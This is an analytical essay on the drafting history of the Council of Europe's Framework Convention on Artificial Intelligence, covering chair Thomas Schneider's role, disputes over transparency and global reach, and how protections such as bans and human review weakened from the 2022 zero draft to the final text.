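# Thomas Schneider and the drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention, 2022 to 2024

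## The committee, its chair and the successive drafts

The first legally binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its full title adds the words "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". A framework convention sets general principles and duties and leaves each state to choose the detailed rules. The Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider chaired the committee that negotiated the treaty. The committee agreed the text in March 2024, about twenty months after he circulated a first proposal, and the wording changed considerably in that time. Critics hold that the negotiators weakened the treaty to suit the United States and other states outside Europe. Schneider says they wrote it so that those states could join. Both claims concern the wording, so readers can partly check them against a series of dated drafts.

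### Who sat on the committee

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its governing body, the Committee of Ministers, set up the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) with effect from January 2022. A predecessor committee had examined from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain.

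The CAI's terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each member state one vote. They also allowed non-voting representatives from the EU as an organisation, UN agencies, five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States), Israel, internet companies and about twenty civil society, professional and research bodies. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay became observers only in October 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023), and Australia followed in December. By then the committee had been through the whole draft once.

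From September 2022, a closed group of potential parties to the treaty did the line-by-line drafting. Observer states could qualify for this group even though they had no vote.

Schneider is Director of International Relations at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications and has the title of ambassador. His lecture slides, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Schneider, 2024), date his time as chair from April 2022 to September 2024. The committee re-elected him by acclamation in April 2023. When his term ended, Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain became chair and Schneider became vice-chair, as the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page shows. As chair, Schneider not only ran the meetings but also wrote the texts from which the states negotiated, together with the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff.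 This drafting role is very important for the first three drafts.

### Two zero drafts

Schneider's first draft is the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), document CAI(2022)07, dated 30 June 2022. Its cover is marked "Restricted" and "Proposal by the Chair". Delegations discussed the draft that September. The International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer, told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the contents might be released "in due course".

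In the event an outside group got there first. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, put the zero draft online in January 2023 together with a compilation of comments that states, companies and campaigners had sent in by early September 2022. Among those comments, as Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* points out, was a request from the Swiss authorities, Schneider's own government, to make the draft public. (Statewatch's introduction has one slip: it describes the zero draft as covering only the public sector, whereas Article 4 covers public and private actors alike.)

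By that time there was a newer text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), document CAI(2023)01, dated 6 January 2023. Its disclaimer names the chair as the draft's author, with the support of the Secretariat. The draft incorporated comments that delegations and observers had made on the first version. Schneider presented it to the plenary of 11 to 13 January and apologised for its lateness, since he had finished it only the week before. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the delegations accepted it as the basis for their work from February onwards, while reserving their positions on its substance and on the provisions of the original zero draft.

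On 3 February the committee told the Secretariat to publish the revised text. At the same meeting Schneider complained of leaks, including leaks of what particular delegations had said, and the Secretariat raised the classification of committee papers from "restricted" to "confidential". According to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023), he argued that delegates must be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". The public could therefore read the text at intervals, but official papers seldom showed who had asked for particular wording. The available sources for that are leaks, press reports and Statewatch's compilation.

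Many people call the revised text of January 2023 simply "the zero draft" because it was the first that the Council of Europe itself released. The Dutch government, for example, offers this document, *Revised zero draft (framework) convention on Artificial Intelligence*, under the Dutch word for "zero version". The text of June 2022 has 28 articles and an appendix on risk assessment, and its Article 14 lists AI practices that states must ban. The January 2023 text has 38 articles and no appendix, and its Article 14 covers accountability and legal liability. In press articles from after February 2023, "the zero draft" usually refers to the January 2023 text, so a reader who looks up the wording in the 2022 document will have the wrong draft.

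### Brackets, asterisks and plain text

The committee finished its first reading, a complete pass through the draft, on 2 June 2023, and the delegations then asked Schneider to consolidate the results by the end of the month. The outcome was the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), document CAI(2023)18, dated 7 July. This time the committee's steering group, the Bureau, had decided in advance to publish the text on the website a week after sending it to delegations, as the Council of Europe's *6th Bureau Meeting* (2023) records.

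This draft contains two kinds of mark, and they mean quite different things. Square brackets enclose wording on which the negotiators have not agreed. Take the seventh paragraph of the preamble, which concerns the misuse of AI. Stripped to its opening words, it looks like this:

> [Opposing the misuse …] / [Striving to prevent …] / [Condemning/concerned by …]

The slashes separate three rival versions. Under the first, the parties would oppose misuse. Under the second, they would strive to prevent "unlawful and unethical uses" of AI systems. The third is much sharper and is aimed at governments. It refers to the documented use of AI by some states for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. Its supporters had not settled whether to condemn the practice or only express concern about it, so a slash also separates those two verbs. The draft does not show which delegation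 wanted which version. The committee could still pick one version, blend them, or drop the paragraph.

In the preamble of January 2023, Schneider had the parties "opposing unlawful and irresponsible use of artificial intelligence technologies". Despite having no brackets, this wording was less settled than the July paragraph, because no one had negotiated it yet. The brackets in the July paragraph resulted from negotiation.

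In the July draft, an asterisk marks a proposal that the chair drafted with the Secretariat's help and that the committee had not yet discussed. Articles 1 to 16 all have one. They cover the purpose of the treaty, the definition of AI, the scope, all the principles, the remedies and the duty to assess risks. Five later articles also have asterisks. The remaining 13 of the 34 articles have provisionally agreed wording. Nine of these are final clauses on matters such as amendment, signature and accession. The other four deal with non-discrimination in carrying out the treaty, the freedom of states to give wider protection, the conference of the parties, and international cooperation.

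The committee completed its first reading without agreeing on the substance. *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), listed the scope, the content of the obligations and the approach to risk among the questions still to be settled. If a protection appears in the January text but is missing from Articles 1 to 16 in July, Schneider had proposed deleting it, but the states had not yet decided to. His instructions were to work from the discussions and the comments received, so the July text is best read as his guess at where a compromise might lie.

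The next draft was the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), document CAI(2023)28, of 18 December. When the second reading closed that month, the Secretariat explained that the aim had been a text "prepared by the Committee, rather than by the Chair and Secretariat", in the words of the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023). The asterisks are gone, but brackets now run through the core of the treaty, and the article on scope alone offers three competing options. The preamble paragraph on misuse is unchanged from July because the committee had spent the second reading on the chapters. All provisions remained under "preliminary scrutiny reservations", which let delegations return to the wording after further checks. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the committee itself decided to make this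 draft public.

Article numbers changed between drafts, so a reference to "Article 14" is ambiguous without a date. That article covers procedural safeguards in the July draft and remedies in the December draft.

| Text | Document | Articles in all | Definition of AI | Scope | Redress and safeguards | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 30 June 2022 | CAI(2022)07 | 28 | Art. 2 | Art. 4 | Art. 7 | Arts. 11–15 |
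| Revised zero draft, 6 January 2023 | CAI(2023)01 | 38 | Art. 2 | Art. 4 | Arts. 19–20 | Art. 24 |
| Consolidated working draft, 7 July 2023 | CAI(2023)18 | 34 | Art. 3 | Art. 4 | Arts. 13–14 | Art. 15 |
| December 2023 draft, 18 December 2023 | CAI(2023)28 | 36 | Art. 2 | Art. 3 | Arts. 14–15 | Art. 16 |

### The AI Act and the calendar

The committee missed the treaty's original deadline of 15 November 2023 by four months, partly because the EU was negotiating its own AI law, the AI Act, at the same time.

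The European Commission did not want a treaty to set rules that the AI Act might then contradict. In August 2022, according to Euractiv reporting that Statewatch summarises, it wrote to EU governments telling them not to engage further in the talks. At the September plenary it openly asked for more time to align the zero draft with the AI Act. Global Partners Digital (2022), a digital rights organisation with observer status, wrote that this effectively barred EU countries from negotiating as individual states. A civil society statement on the website of CAIDP, a research and advocacy group, went further, saying the move "essentially suspends" their participation. EU members held 27 of the 46 votes, so the other states could usefully negotiate little without them.

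The Commission received its mandate to negotiate for the EU in November 2022 and took part from January 2023. Schneider's timeline dates the start of negotiations to 1 January 2023, six months after the zero draft went out. The terms of reference provided for three plenary meetings in 2022, but the committee held two.

The EU may also have influenced the order of work. AlgorithmWatch, another observer organisation, published a statement objecting to an EU proposal to begin with "provisions of lesser consequences, such as the preamble". In early 2023 the committee began with the final clauses, the preamble and the chapter on follow-up, and reached the definitions, scope and principles only in April. The meeting reports do not give the EU's wishes as the reason, so the similarity is only suggestive.

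The second delay is harder to attribute to the AI Act. According to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting* (2023), many delegations said in April 2023 that they wanted a second reading, and the committee doubted that it could finish by September, its working target. In June the Secretariat confirmed that the work would run into 2024. The EU's diplomatic service attributed this to the complexity of the subject and the need for more technical work. At the same June meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023), a Commission official briefed delegates on the AI Act, which was entering its final negotiations, and the EU wanted the treaty to be fully compatible with that unfinished law. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) observed that month that the treaty's timing "starts aligning with the EU legislative agenda". That surely suited the EU, but the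 new end date came from the Council of Europe's own schedule. It wanted ministers to adopt the treaty at its 75th anniversary session in May 2024, which required a finished text by mid-March. To meet that deadline, the committee worked faster than planned, holding six plenaries in 2023 instead of the four provided for in its terms of reference.

The third and last reading opened at the plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), Schneider asked delegates to leave the black text alone and look for compromises on the red text. The working versions from this stage were confidential, but in March the journalist Luca Bertuzzi leaked one before the official text was released. CADE's *Council of Europe* (2024), a note on the leak, warned that the document was unofficial and subject to change. The leaked draft is therefore evidence about the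 last weeks of bargaining but a poor source for what the final treaty required.

The committee approved the final text at its meeting of 11 to 14 March 2024. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024) is dated 14 March, and Schneider gives the same date. The official version then became public through the adoption procedure. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed amendments in April, and the ministers' deputies approved the text on 30 April as document CM(2024)52-prov2. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Nine states, including the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom, signed that day, and the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members.

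## Schneider's case for a treaty with global reach, and the case against it

Nine states signed the treaty when it opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and two of them, Israel and the United States, were not members of the Council of Europe. Schneider had argued since 2022 that the treaty should be open to states like these. His critics reply that the committee gave up too much to get them to sign, and that he helped it do so.

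### The argument for reach

Most of Schneider's public statements on this point date from before the committee agreed the text in March 2024. When he spoke at the 2022 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN conference, the only draft was his own restricted one. According to the IGF transcript, he described the framework convention as an "umbrella" that would leave each country room to carry out the principles in its own cultural and institutional setting. He admitted that combining a common umbrella with that much flexibility would be a challenge, and said he did not yet know where the committee would end up.

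At the same session, Jan Kleijssen, then the Council of Europe's director for the information society, cited the organisation's 2001 Cybercrime Convention as a precedent. Nigeria had recently become the 67th state to ratify it, and Kleijssen wanted the AI treaty to follow that example.

Schneider returned to the subject in October 2023, at the IGF in Kyoto, while the second reading was under way. He said the countries involved shared the same goals but had different legal and social traditions. The committee therefore "cannot just rely on one continent or one country's framework", according to the transcript in IGF's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023). He thought it would be fairly easy to have governments commit themselves to some rules, but hard to deal with the private sector, because states differ so much in how they make companies respect human rights.

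In early 2024, before the last reading was finished, Schneider put the case more bluntly in *AI regulation*, published by Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service. He said other countries would not be inclined to sign if the drafters considered only what was good for Europe. He wanted rules that were "conducive to innovation" and that the countries with the largest AI industries could accept, because otherwise Europe would remain a "closed club".

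Schneider gave his fullest explanation in June 2024, after the agreement, at the European internet governance conference EuroDIG. In the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), he recalled "hard fights" over whether the committee should instead write a European convention, based much more closely on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court. He and the Secretariat were convinced that the treaty should try for global reach, because most AI systems come from countries outside the EU or outside Europe altogether. Those countries share Europe's values, he said, but implement them differently.

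The foreign origin of many AI systems gives only limited support to the case for a global treaty, because European rules can reach those systems when someone sells or uses them in Europe. Schneider explained in 2022 that the EU's AI Act covers whoever acts in the EU market. The case for global reach is mainly about people outside Europe, since a treaty among European states alone could not protect people in the United States or Japan, or bind the governments there. The case also has a gap, because the foreign developers are mostly companies, and the United States and its allies wanted the treaty's duties to apply only to public bodies.

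Doubts also came from outside Europe. An Egyptian AI adviser, a former vice-chair of UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, told the 2022 session that global negotiations tend to end in the lowest common denominator. She added that many developing countries see such treaties as a Western attempt to impose values and priorities. She would have preferred regional treaties with bridges between them. Gregor Strojin, who had chaired the predecessor committee, accepted that the danger of a lowest common denominator was real, but said states had a responsibility to go well beyond it.

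### What the observers wanted, and what it cost

At the same EuroDIG session, David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, said the observers' job was to keep the convention "as applicable as possible to the greatest number of states". He estimated that Europe and the other participants agreed on 99 per cent of the substance but differed clearly on the rest. The observers challenged the text wherever it might shut out Canada or a later applicant.

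He had also often argued during the negotiations that the treaty did not depend on the AI Act, and this did not always please the European Commission. He said a European body of law was "not interesting to Canada" when that country was signing an international treaty.

Fairchild conceded that the result was "perhaps reductive", since the delegations had to concentrate on the points where they could agree. Treaties usually raise national laws to a common higher level, but here most countries had no AI law to start from. An audience member, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz, asked what a binding convention added if states could leave its implementation to self-regulation by companies. Fairchild answered that a partial agreement was better than none, and that the parties could add protocols later.

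Mario Hernández Ramos, Spain's chief negotiator, said that Spain and others had wanted more ambitious protection, including a specific bill of rights for AI. They gave that up because some governments did not want an international law in place before they had detailed national ones, and could not have won support for it at home. He said very general principles were "the only way to have them on board", but he still thought the compromise was worthwhile.

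A Spanish negotiator who supported the outcome says that negotiators accepted weaker wording to keep non-European states in the talks, which largely settles that part of the dispute in the critics' favour. Critics and supporters still disagree about whether the committee had the authority to pursue global reach in this way, whether it did so fairly, and whether the reach was worth having.

### What the mandate asked for

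Swissinfo pointed out that the committee's terms of reference call for "a global view of the subject" and for inclusive consultation with international partners. They do not call for as many signatures as possible. Schneider answered that a global approach was part of his mandate and that the negotiating parties wanted it. He had written on the Council of Europe's website that "we all agree" on an instrument attractive to as many states as possible from all regions.

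The critics have the stronger argument about the wording of the terms of reference, since a committee can take a global view of AI and still write a demanding treaty for a few states. But the same terms gave five observer states and Israel a place in the talks, and Fairchild read them as inviting the world to help write the treaty instead of receiving a finished one. The mandate allowed the committee to aim for wide membership but did not require it. The committee chose that aim, with its chair in favour, and the "hard fights" that Schneider recalled in June 2024 are hard to reconcile with his earlier "we all agree".

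Seeking global reach gave states influence over the text even if they had no vote, because the committee wanted their signatures and they could refuse to sign. The law firm Akin Gump's note *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States and allies such as Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened to stay out over the treaty's scope. Of these, only the United Kingdom had a vote. During the final week of talks, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* observed that the treaty would lose power and reach without the American, Canadian and Japanese signatures.

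### The closed drafting group

Non-governmental organisations could attend only the plenary meetings, not those of the closed drafting group. Their exclusion became a public controversy in January 2023, when the news site Euractiv reported, in a passage that Statewatch quotes, that it followed a US request "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the committee had taken no formal decision, but the Secretariat recorded the US proposal in the minutes as if it had been decided. The sources said that the US had pressured the Secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature.

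Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which summarises the Euractiv report, lists AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and the Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations among those excluded. They protested that the exclusion went against the Council of Europe's own standards on civil participation in political decisions. Seven organisations jointly reminded the Council of Europe of its mandate in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*.

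Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP, writing with Karine Caunes, made the most developed case against the closed meetings in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They also said that non-member states had urged the change, but their article appeared shortly after Euractiv's and may not be independent evidence. Civil society had taken part in every meeting of the predecessor committee for two years. The three writers considered the new arrangement a breach of the terms of reference.

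They also thought that the Council of Europe had picked the wrong precedent. Its model was the Cybercrime Convention, whose drafters were concerned above all with cooperation between police forces. When the organisation modernised its data protection treaty, known in its new form as Convention 108+, civil society had a seat at the table and helped shape the outcome. (Swissinfo makes the same comparison but dates Convention 108+ to 1981, the year of the original treaty.)

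Schneider defended the closed group on practical grounds. Delegates "need an environment they feel comfortable in", he told Swissinfo, because only then can they find a compromise and convince their governments that they gave everything in the negotiations. Euractiv attributed a similar reason to the United States, and both concern what delegates can say when they will not be quoted.

His defence has some merit. Diplomats find it hard to abandon a position they have stated in public, and this committee had to reconcile many legal systems quickly. The Cybercrime Convention had attracted 67 ratifications, whereas Fairchild mentioned that Canada had not signed Convention 108+. But one country's absence is weak evidence that open drafting deters states.

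Organisations excluded from the drafting group could comment in plenary and propose amendments, but by then the governments had already struck their compromises, and participants told Swissinfo that the procedure made these impossible to correct. In Kyoto, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, Bjørn Berge, nevertheless presented the process as not limited to governments, although the drafting group was limited to them.

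The Verfassungsblog article blamed the European Commission as well as the observers, saying that the Commission had slowed the talks. It also complained that many delegates now came from economic ministries and had negotiated the AI Act, where one would expect human rights experts. If this is right, European governments weakened the human rights expertise at the talks through their choice of delegates.

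### Moderator and author

Euractiv's sources, as Swissinfo quotes them, said that Schneider and the Secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations". They had allegedly pushed the arguments of the United States and other observers and set aside arguments against them. Euractiv also suggested a national motive, as a diplomatic success would help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister who was running for Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

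Schneider called the accusation of partiality unfair and said all sides accused him of giving their position too little attention. He described himself as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express an opinion. He said that when in doubt he would include one more proposed amendment, even if he was sure it could never win a majority. He also said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years. Nothing in the reporting contradicts this, and the Berset theory is the weakest part of the accusation.

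Schneider was more than a moderator in the period up to July 2023, when he and the Secretariat wrote both zero drafts and proposed most of the articles in the consolidated working draft. Delegations could and did change his text, but they had to find support for each change, which gave him more influence than a moderator has, however carefully he listened. "Moderator" fairly describes some of his other work. The July and December 2023 drafts contain bracketed alternatives, as one would expect from a chair who includes every serious proposal.

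His later remarks at EuroDIG also count against the claim. He said he had been convinced that the treaty should aim for global reach, a question that had divided the committee. That opinion does not show that he suppressed anyone's arguments, and a chair may reasonably want a treaty that many states will join. But he agreed with the observers on this question rather than with those who wanted a more European text.

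The reply that all sides complained is weak evidence either way, since a biased chair can also annoy the side he favours. And all the media criticism that Schneider recalled at EuroDIG was for being "too inviting to non-European countries".

The best evidence in Schneider's favour is probably the praise for his handling of the talks from Hernández Ramos, who had wanted more protection than he got. Hernández Ramos was not neutral, since he had sat on the committee's steering group and was speaking on a panel that Schneider moderated. Still, Euractiv's sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the drafting group can check what they say about its meetings. The privacy of those meetings, which Schneider defended, also makes it harder for him to clear himself.

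### Who has joined

A state that signs a treaty does not have to carry out its obligations until the state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
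|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| November 2024 to September 2025 | Liechtenstein, Montenegro, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia | None |

Schneider can claim a partial success on signatures. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, and five of them signed, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries that had signed after the first year, and the four that have signed since are all European members. China, the main producer of AI systems besides the United States, took no part in the negotiations.

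Ratification has gone much worse, and only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). EU governments approved the conclusion of the treaty on 21 April (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026), and the EU completed ratification on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

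The treaty is not in force. As the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed, it takes effect just over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five, and at least four more are needed.

The United States signed the convention on the first day but has not ratified it. Swissinfo had predicted this in early 2024, because ratification needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which American lawmakers thought unlikely. Schneider told Swissinfo that he did not know whether the United States would sign, but that a signature would send a strong signal and that American participation in the negotiations mattered to other countries. Canada and Japan signed five months after the United States, which fits his view, although both had been in the talks from the start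 and had their own reasons to sign.

So far the concessions have persuaded countries outside Europe to sign the treaty, but none of them is yet bound by it. Only the EU has ratified, and it needed the treaty least. Hernández Ramos said at EuroDIG that the 27 EU countries would have no difficulty with the private sector, since the AI Act already covered it, and that the problem lay with everyone else. Two years is too soon to call the strategy a failure, since the Cybercrime Convention took two decades to reach 67 ratifications. But Fairchild's half a loaf depends on states ratifying. The delay also holds back the wider membership that Schneider wanted, because countries that took no part in the negotiations can join only once the treaty is in force.

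## How the protections changed from draft to draft

In the last week of the talks, in March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called the draft treaty a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework". CADE, which reports the statement in *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, adds that the negotiations had "significantly weakened" the original version. The Supervisor's representatives sat in the EU's delegation during the talks, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Part of the Supervisor's criticism concerned which bodies the treaty would bind. To test CADE's claim about the rest of the treaty, the table below follows individual provisions through all five texts. Its last column gives the treaty as the Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature.

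| Provision | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Art. 14: listed practices "shall be banned"; Art. 13: possible ban on others | Art. 24(3): "possibility" of a ban | Art. 15(3): "mechanisms" for a ban or other measures | Art. 16(3): same wording, in brackets | Art. 16(4): "assess the need" for a ban or other measures |
| Human review | Art. 7(2): a right | Art. 20(1): a right | Art. 14(1): "procedural guarantees" | Art. 15(1): guarantees, "recognising the importance of human review" | Art. 15(1): guarantees only |
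| Democratic institutions | Art. 5(1): "ensure" | Art. 7: "all necessary measures" | Art. 6(2): "necessary measures to ensure" | Art. 5(1): measures that "seek to ensure" | Art. 5(1): same |
| Health and environment | Arts. 5(2) and 15(a) | Art. 11: duty to preserve both | No article of their own | Art. 11: health, with environment in brackets | Preamble only, plus a word in Art. 19 |
| Risk management | Arts. 11–12: common method, duty to mitigate | Arts. 24–25: guidance, duty to mitigate | Art. 15: eight requirements | Art. 16: same, in brackets | Art. 16: seven requirements |
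| Supervision | Art. 18: independent authorities | Art. 29: same | Art. 25: independent "mechanisms" | Art. 26: same | Art. 26: same |
| Definition of AI | Art. 2: machine-based system | Art. 2: algorithmic system | Art. 3: algorithmic system | Art. 2: OECD wording | Art. 2: OECD wording |

### Bans

Article 14 of the Council of Europe's zero draft prohibited three uses of AI. Public authorities could not use AI with biometrics "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals". Nobody could use social scoring to decide who gets essential services if people suffered unjustified treatment as a result, or treatment unrelated to the setting the data came from. Public authorities also could not use AI in any other way incompatible with the core values of democratic societies.

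The biometric ban had no exceptions. Read literally, it would have stopped a border authority from using AI to match a traveller's face to a passport photograph, which few governments were likely to accept. But the committee could have narrowed the ban instead of dropping it.

The list was gone by January 2023. Article 24(3) required only that each state "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban where its own authority thought one necessary. This was what remained of Article 13 of the zero draft, which covered unacceptable risks outside the list and allowed a ban only as a last resort. The largest single loss of protection in the series therefore came in a text that Schneider wrote after the first round of comments, when the negotiations proper were only beginning. The draft does not show who wanted the list removed.

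Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) called the January text "a step in the right direction" but noted that it had no explicit prohibitions and no categories of high-risk systems. The organisation compared the draft with the predecessor committee's final report, which had named biometric categorisation and social scoring as examples of AI that might pose an unacceptable risk. The original zero draft had turned those examples into prohibitions, in much the same words.

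The July wording was firmer again and would have required states to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The December draft repeated this, with the entire article in brackets. Under the final Article 16(4), a state must "assess the need" for a ban or other measures where it considers a use incompatible with those values.

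If a government concluded that emotion recognition in police interviews violates human rights, the practice would already be illegal under the zero draft. Under the July draft, the government would need a mechanism for banning the practice or otherwise dealing with it. Under the final text, the government would have to consider whether a ban is needed. Article 4 would also oblige it to keep its use of AI consistent with its existing human rights obligations, so it could not simply continue the practice, but that duty comes mostly from other treaties.

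Campaigners had by then lowered their own demands. In *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), published three days before the date of the July draft, eleven organisations including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials called for "clear guidelines and criteria" for prohibitions, but did not ask for the June 2022 list to be restored. Their detailed demand nearly repeats Article 24(3) of the January draft.

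A news report of February 2024 seems at odds with these drafts. The Italian agency ANSA wrote that the Council of Europe was calling for a global ban on practices ranging "from amplification of disinformation to mass surveillance", and that Schneider had described this as the "clear signal" the organisation wanted to send. The latest public draft at that point, from December, banned no practices. It mentioned unlawful surveillance only in the preamble, as one of three rival wordings, and no draft had named the amplification of disinformation as a banned practice. The overstatement may well be the agency's, since it quoted only the words "clear signal" from Schneider. "Signal" is a fair word for the preamble the committee settled on, in which the parties oppose the use of AI "for repressive purposes", including through unlawful surveillance and censorship.

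### Human review, and rights recast as principles

The zero draft gave people "a right to human review" where an AI system took or substantially informed a decision affecting their rights. The January draft, in the copy published by the Dutch government, kept this right in Article 20. Schneider's July proposal replaced it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", a phrase that can include human review but does not require it. The second reading restored a mention of human review but not the right to it. Article 15 of the December draft opened by "recognising the importance of human review", with "oversight" as an alternative. Drafters normally put such phrases in a preamble, where they guide interpretation but create no obligations. The final version of the article omits the phrase.

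A reluctant government could have made the original right nearly worthless, because Article 7(5) of the zero draft left the grounds for exercising it to domestic law, and Article 8 let states restrict it for reasons that included "the economic well-being of the country".

The right to know when one is dealing with an AI system was weakened more gradually. The first two drafts gave everyone this right and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The July draft kept both, but people did not have to be told when the use of AI was obvious. The December draft replaced the right to know with a duty to notify and dropped the option of a human. Under the final text, states must "seek to ensure" notification "as appropriate for the context". The zero draft had also promised explanations in plain language, but these were gone by January. Under the final Article 14, people must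 still receive enough information to contest a decision.

The eleven organisations saw a pattern in changes of this kind. They argued that the treaty should not reformulate established rights as "mere principles", because states could then treat them as guidelines to apply under their domestic law. Privacy and equality were already under the heading "Fundamental principles" in June 2022, so for those two rights the complaint is not about a change between drafts. Article 21 of the final text preserves whatever rights people have under other laws and treaties, so the treaty does not take privacy or equality away.

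The complaint is much stronger for the procedural rights. Article 1 of the January draft referred to "principles, rules and rights". In July this became "principles and obligations", and the final Article 1 refers only to "provisions". According to the explanatory report, the Council of Europe intended no provision "to create new human rights or human rights obligations". That aim is coherent for a framework convention, but it excludes a right to have a person review an automated decision, because such a right would probably have been new in many of the negotiating states. Article 14 similarly requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a state's international obligations.

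The later texts partly addressed the organisations' concern about domestic law. Schneider's July draft let states make exceptions to the principles on a long list of grounds already permitted under their law, including "important economic and financial interests of the State". The December and final texts omit the list, leaving a milder clause under which states implement the principles in a manner appropriate to their legal systems.

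### "Ensure" and "seek to ensure"

The first two drafts used the verb "ensure" almost everywhere. This required states to achieve a result, while "seek to ensure" would have required them only to try. The main exception was public consultation, for which states had only to "strive".

The Council of Europe's December draft shows the negotiators arguing over individual words. They had agreed on "seek to ensure" for the duty to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions, but for accountability, privacy and the duty to notify people, "seek" was in brackets, not yet agreed. The final text uses "ensure" for accountability and privacy, and "seek to ensure" for notification. It also adds the softer wording to Article 16(3), which concerns whether states adequately address the harm that AI systems do.

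There is a reasonable argument for requiring states only to seek to protect democracy. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the June 2024 EuroDIG session, David Fairchild of Canada said that delegates understood human rights well but had little case law or common understanding of what a binding duty to uphold democracy would mean, so they "had to go down to basic principles". Schneider asked whether anyone really wanted states to be obliged to regulate the media on questions of truth, and said this would be impossible in Switzerland. A government that had to guarantee that AI manipulated no voter might end up policing speech. This concern probably helps explain why the July draft's protection against "undue influence or manipulation" became a duty to seek to protect people's "ability to freely form opinions".

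No such argument applies to safety. Article 11 of the July draft obliged states to have adequate requirements for safety, security, performance, data quality, cybersecurity and robustness. The final Article 12 drops the word "safety". It obliges states to take measures, "as appropriate", to "promote the reliability" of AI systems, and these measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. This is one of the changes that most weakened the text, and critics have said surprisingly little about it.

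From December most duties also begin with "adopt or maintain measures". The explanatory report says that existing laws may therefore be enough, and that administrative and even non-binding measures can count. This gives states with poor laws more room to argue that they already comply.

### Health, the environment and a shorter list of grounds

The zero draft required AI development to rest on sustainability and "the need to protect the environment". The January draft added a separate one-sentence article obliging states to preserve public health and the environment. Schneider's July text dropped that article and kept the environment only as a factor in risk assessment and public consultation. The committee restored the article in December, with "health" agreed and "and the environment" in brackets. The final text omits the article, but its preamble encourages states to consider wider effects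 on health, the environment and employment, and Article 19 mentions "environmental" implications as a subject for public discussion.

Between December and March, the negotiators dropped a protection for health that had not been in brackets. They were entitled to do so because every provision was still open to further scrutiny.

The clause on carrying out the treaty without discrimination also became less specific. In the Council of Europe's July draft, it was one of the few articles with provisionally agreed wording, and the first reading had added gender identity to its list of forbidden grounds. By December, the list had become "any ground, as provided for in applicable international law". The final version refers to states' "international human rights obligations". The shorter wording no longer names specific grounds, though it may cover the same people in a state with strong obligations.

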